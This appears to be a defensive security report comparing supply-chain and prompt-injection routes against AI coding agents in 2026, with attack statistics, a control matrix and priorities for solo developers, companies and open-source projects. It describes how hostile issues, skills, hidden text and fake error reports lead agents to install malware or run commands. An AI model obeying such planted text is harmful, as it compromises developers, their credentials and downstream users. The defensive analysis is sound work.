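Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 37 supply-chain campaigns and 497 malicious packages in the first half of 2026, compared with 14 campaigns and 111 packages in all of 2025. May was the busiest month, with 14 campaigns and 346 packages, 70 percent of the half-year total. It also reports that npm accounts for 79 percent of the malicious items in Phoenix Security's collection, and that Microsoft's VS Code marketplace had seven campaigns in 18 months.

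In July, Phoenix Security's *The acceleration curve* put the whole collection at 106 campaigns, up from 59 in the June edition. The increase of 47 is larger than the firm's count for the first half of the year, so the firm probably added older cases or changed how it divides attacks into campaigns. Figures from the two editions therefore shouldn't be treated as one trend. One group, TeamPCP, accounts for 26 of the 106 campaigns.

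*Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026), written for the security firm Rubrik, covers more than 400 incidents between January 1 and July 28. That is over ten times the number of campaigns Phoenix counted in a period only a month shorter. Both totals can be right, because one campaign may cause many incidents.

Package counts differ even more. ReversingLabs (2026) reports that its detections of malicious packages rose by 73 percent in 2025. SecurityBrief US cites a figure from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, that shows a rise of 1,444 percent for the same year.

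Spam may explain part of the difference. The security firm Sonatype counted 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Of these, 56 percent were "repository abuse", such as packages that promote spam links or collect cryptocurrency tokens. Another 28 percent were potentially unwanted programs, a category that includes empty packages. The remaining packages, about 73,000, included credential stealers and backdoors. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* gives a running total of 1.8 million packages, which presumably includes a similar share of spam.

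The number of packages is also a poor guide to the number of victims. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that published only eight packages in about three years. Aikido counted 1,381 versions infected by the keyv worm, nearly three times Phoenix's total for the first half of the year.

The sources agree that attacks through packages have grown and that npm has the most. ReversingLabs found that malicious activity on npm more than doubled in 2025, while detections fell by 43 percent on PyPI and by 60 percent on NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET. Those declines coincided with stricter login and publishing rules, though attackers may simply have moved to npm. A JavaScript team therefore has more reason than a Python team to defend against package attacks first. These counts don't measure how likely a particular team is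 to install a malicious package.

### The routes compared

| Route | Seen in real attacks | Reach of one success | Would a better model help? | Cost of the main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked package release | Often | Thousands of machines or more | No | Low: a minimum release age |
| Unfamiliar or invented package | Many malicious packages, few known cases of an agent choosing one | Whoever installs it, usually few | Little so far | Moderate: a person approves new names |
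| Extension or assistant update | Occasionally | Thousands of machines | No | Low for one person, moderate for a company |
| Tool server | A few cases | Every user of the server | Only against misleading text | Moderate: pinned versions and narrow tokens |
| Skill | Often on open marketplaces | Hard to measure | Partly | Low if the team writes its own |
| Instruction or settings file | Rarely alone, though worms plant settings | Everyone who opens the repository | Only for instructions | Low: required review |
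| Outside text, read by a developer's agent | Few confirmed cases | Usually one developer | Yes, but not completely | Moderate: approvals or split sessions |
| Outside text, read by a pipeline agent | Few confirmed cases, often aimed at one project | One project, then possibly its users | Yes, but not completely | Low if the agent only applies labels |

The routes differ most clearly in the reach column. AsyncAPI's four packages had about 2.96 million weekly downloads, and the malicious versions were available for about four hours. If downloads had been spread evenly over the week and everyone had received the newest version, people and build servers would have fetched the malware about 70,000 times. Lockfiles will have kept the real number well below that. By comparison, a hostile issue normally reaches only the agents working on one project.

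An attack through an issue can reach many more people if the agent that reads the issue is close to a release job, as the Cline case showed. The table therefore separates a developer's agent from a pipeline agent, even though both may read the same text.

### Two views of the main threat

One view is that prompt injection is the main problem. David C argues that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, so any text an agent reads could carry an attack. The other evidence for this view is high success rates in laboratory tests and working attacks on commercial products. A team that holds this view would start by controlling what its agents read and what they can do afterwards.

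The other view is that most of the observed harm is ordinary malware in a new form, so defenders should protect packages, extensions and credentials first. The evidence for it is incidents with known victims, such as the year's npm worms and the altered Claude Code extension. Cisco Talos, writing about supply-chain attacks in general, calls protecting identity "key" and includes build pipelines in that advice. It also mentions the compromise of Trivy, a tool that teams use to look for supply-chain flaws, so adding a scanner can give attackers another way in.

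The evidence favours the second view partly because malicious packages are easier to count. Any security firm can download a malicious package from a public registry, but outsiders can't see a hostile sentence in a private support ticket, and the victim may see only an odd command run under a developer's account. Injections are therefore probably undercounted more than malicious packages are.

Vendors' incentives distort the evidence on both kinds of attack. Phoenix advertises its package scanner beside its count of campaigns, and Tenet reported an 85 percent success rate for an attack that it offers a tool against. This doesn't make their figures false, but each firm looks hardest for the threat its products address.

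A rough calculation shows how much undercounting would matter. The GitHub census found one attack per 3.3 million items, all in hidden text. If the true rate were 100 times higher, a team whose agents read 1,000 public items a month would have about a 30 percent chance of encountering at least one attack in a year. If attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time, as they did against the weakest model in the replay test, the team's chance of a successful attack that year would be about 7 percent, compared with 0.07 percent at the measured rate. A project whose agent held publishing credentials couldn't ignore a 7 percent risk. A developer who rarely reads strangers' issues would have a much lower risk.

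Some of the same attacks could support either view. Guo and colleagues found almost no prompt injection among the malicious skills they collected, but they also describe the fake prerequisite in one of them, google-workspace, as a phishing message rewritten for agents. The skill installs malware through an instruction that a model follows, so it could be classed as malware or as prompt injection. They also cite a coordinated campaign in which the security firm Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills. Classifying that one campaign differently could reverse a comparison based on the number of items.

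Starting with packages and credentials is also safer if a team has misjudged the threat. The team may still be compromised by a hostile issue, but the attacker will find less to steal, whereas starting with text filters gives almost no protection from a hijacked package. Better models are likely to reduce the risk from text over time, but not the risk from hijacked packages.

The second view is therefore the better guide for developers' machines. The first view is right for an agent that reads strangers' text unsupervised, because the attacker needs at most a free account and can keep trying. In both settings, the way injection works is a good reason not to rely on the model as the last line of defence.

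### Which controls cover several routes

In the matrix, "prevents" means a control stops most attacks on a route if people apply it properly. "Part" means it stops some of them, "limits" means it reduces the damage, and a dash means it has little or no effect.

| Control | Hijacked package | Unfamiliar package | Extension | Tool server | Skill | Instruction or settings file | Outside text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
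| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Disposable machine with a network allow-list | Limits | Limits | Limits, if the editor runs inside | Limits, if the server runs inside | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Minimum release age for packages | Prevents | Part | – | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Approved packages and versions, through a proxy | Prevents | Prevents | – | Part | Part | Part | Part |
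| Install scripts blocked | Part | Part | – | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Delayed, pinned updates for extensions and tool servers | – | – | Prevents | Part | – | – | – |
| A person reviews skills, instruction files and settings | – | – | – | – | Prevents | Prevents | – |
| Hidden text removed, reading separated from acting | – | – | – | Part | – | – | Part |
| Pipeline agent starts only for trusted authors | – | – | – | – | – | Part | Prevents, in pipelines |
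| Stronger model or automatic classifier | – | – | – | Part | Part | Part | Part |

Package controls also help against attacks through outside text, because many of these attacks, such as the fake Sentry report, end with the agent installing something. The controls don't help if the text leads the agent to run a command that is already on the machine.

Only the first two controls help in every column, and both do so by limiting damage. Neither replaces a review of the code the agent writes. Extensions have the fewest useful controls, and a team that has worked hard on packages, skills and issues may have done nothing about extensions.

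For a team whose developers use agents interactively, the matrix and the route comparison suggest this order:

1. Require package releases to be several days old, and block install scripts. These settings take minutes and address the most frequent serious route.
2. Remove production keys, broad repository tokens and publishing credentials from the machines where agents run.
3. Run the agent, and preferably the editor, in an isolated machine with a network allow-list.
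4. Remove extensions nobody needs and delay updates to the rest.
5. Have a person approve new packages, skills and tool servers, along with changes to instruction and settings files.
6. Strip hidden text from outside material, and restrict the agent's tools while it reads that material.

The first step comes before removing credentials because it is so quick. If both took a week, removing credentials should come first, since it limits the damage from every attack route. Defending against outside text comes last because the second and third steps already limit what a hijacked agent can do, and recent models refuse most of the injections known from real attacks.

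Ordinary vulnerability scanning isn't on the list. Phoenix says that none of its 106 campaigns had a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, while the attack was under way, so a scanner that relies on that catalogue would have missed all of them at the time. Scanning is still worth doing to find known flaws in legitimate packages.

### Three cases

| Priority | Solo developer | Company with private repositories and many extensions | Open-source project with an automatic triage agent |
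|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release-age and install-script settings | Package proxy with a minimum release age | No shell, secrets or code-write access for the triage agent |
| 2 | Valuable keys off the laptop | Approved extensions with delayed updates | Separate release job, with a person approving each release |
| 3 | Agent in a sandbox or virtual machine | Narrow credentials and isolated development machines | Instruction files loaded only from the main branch |
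| 4 | Fewer extensions, and skills written at home | Review of skills, tool servers, instruction files and settings | Lockfile and minimum release age |
| 5 | Manual mode for strangers' text | Split sessions for tickets and error reports | Maintainers' own extensions and credentials |

**The solo developer** mostly needs controls that don't require upkeep. A package proxy would take too much time, so the release-age setting is the practical choice. There is also nobody to share the reviewing, which is another reason to write skills rather than download them.

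The order changes if the developer maintains a popular package. An attacker who steals the developer's login can reach everyone who installs the package, as happened with keyv, so keeping the developer's laptop free of malware also protects those users. Securing the publishing account and requiring approval for each release should then come first.

**The company** can spread a fixed cost over many people, which makes the proxy worthwhile.

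Approved extensions rise from fourth place to second because the company depends on so many publishers. Suppose its developers use extensions from 150 publishers, and each publisher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shipping a malicious update in a year. If the risks are independent, the company has about a 14 percent chance of receiving at least one. Cutting the list to 40 publishers reduces that to about 4 percent. The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption, but at any low rate the risk is almost proportional to the number of publishers.

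Extension controls also come before isolation here because they are quicker to introduce. An administrator can enforce a list of approved extensions centrally, while moving every editor into a virtual machine could take months. The company should start removing production keys from laptops during the move.

Outside text ranks fifth because strangers can't open issues in private repositories. It should move up if the company connects an agent to customer tickets, especially if that agent can also access customer records. A company with one public repository and a triage agent should use the open-source order for that repository.

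**The open-source project** defends against outside text first because strangers can send text directly to its agent. More than half of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found targeted maintainers' own agents, so the average attack rate across GitHub probably understates this project's risk. The project also publishes software, so a successful attack could reach its users.

Turning the agent off may take less effort than any other control. Volunteers should compare the time the agent saves with the time they would spend securing its workflow and checking its work.

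The release job comes second because it determines whether a bad issue affects one project or thousands of machines. Extensions come last only if nobody can publish directly from a maintainer's laptop. If a laptop still holds a publishing token, removing it belongs with the first item.

### What official guidance recommends

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), describes five groups of risk: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It doesn't rank prompt injection against supply-chain attacks.

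Most of its recommendations match controls near the top of the general order. The agencies call for minimal privileges, credentials that expire when a job ends, isolation, and an approved list of tools and versions. They also want system designers, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They recommend filters for prompt injection but say input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, which supports ranking the filters below limits on access.

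Two points in the agencies' guidance are harder to apply to coding agents. The agencies advise keeping outside components up to date, but a minimum release age keeps the newest version out for several days. A team can do both by making exceptions for urgent security fixes. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the login fix, and many companies already use agents for such work. Those companies could at least follow the advice when granting access, by keeping agents away from production systems and customer data.

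In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent. These measures help a team notice an attack, but a worm that steals a token within seconds may finish before anyone reacts.

NIST, the US standards agency, was still working on its advice in June. Vaughan's *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the agency was drafting overlays, which adapt its existing security controls to AI systems, and that a concept paper on agent identity had drawn more than 200 comments. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that companies and other groups most often asked NIST to extend existing frameworks instead of creating new ones. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that asked for this, and large suppliers have an interest in keeping rules they already follow. Still,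 the request makes sense for packages and credentials, where existing controls apply with little change.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, comes closest to an official ranking. Its list of risks for AI agents puts goal hijacking first, followed by tool misuse, abuse of identity or privileges, and supply-chain vulnerabilities, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. This order seems to support treating injection as the main problem, though it is a better guide for the triage agent than for a developer's laptop because the list covers agents of every kind, including many that never install a package.

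OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* is more useful for coding agents because it gives controls for each route. It recommends using sandboxes and temporary credentials, limiting network access, and reviewing instruction files as carefully as changes to the build pipeline. It also warns against giving deployment credentials to pipeline agents that only need to read code.

OWASP recommends blocking packages below a minimum age and suggests being suspicious of any created less than 30 days ago. The team also needs a minimum age for each release, because a hijacked release of a ten-year-old library would pass a check on the package's creation date. Thirty days may also be too short for packages with invented names.

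OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), written with the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, advises maintainers, security engineers and the wider open-source community. One of its concerns is the volume of AI-generated contributions and vulnerability reports. A long queue of these leaves maintainers less time to check an agent's verdict or read a stranger's pull request.

OpenSSF has also published guidance on the instructions developers give to code assistants. Good instructions may improve the code an agent writes, but security rules did little to stop the attacks in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Having written such rules is therefore not a good reason for a team to postpone any of the controls in the matrix.
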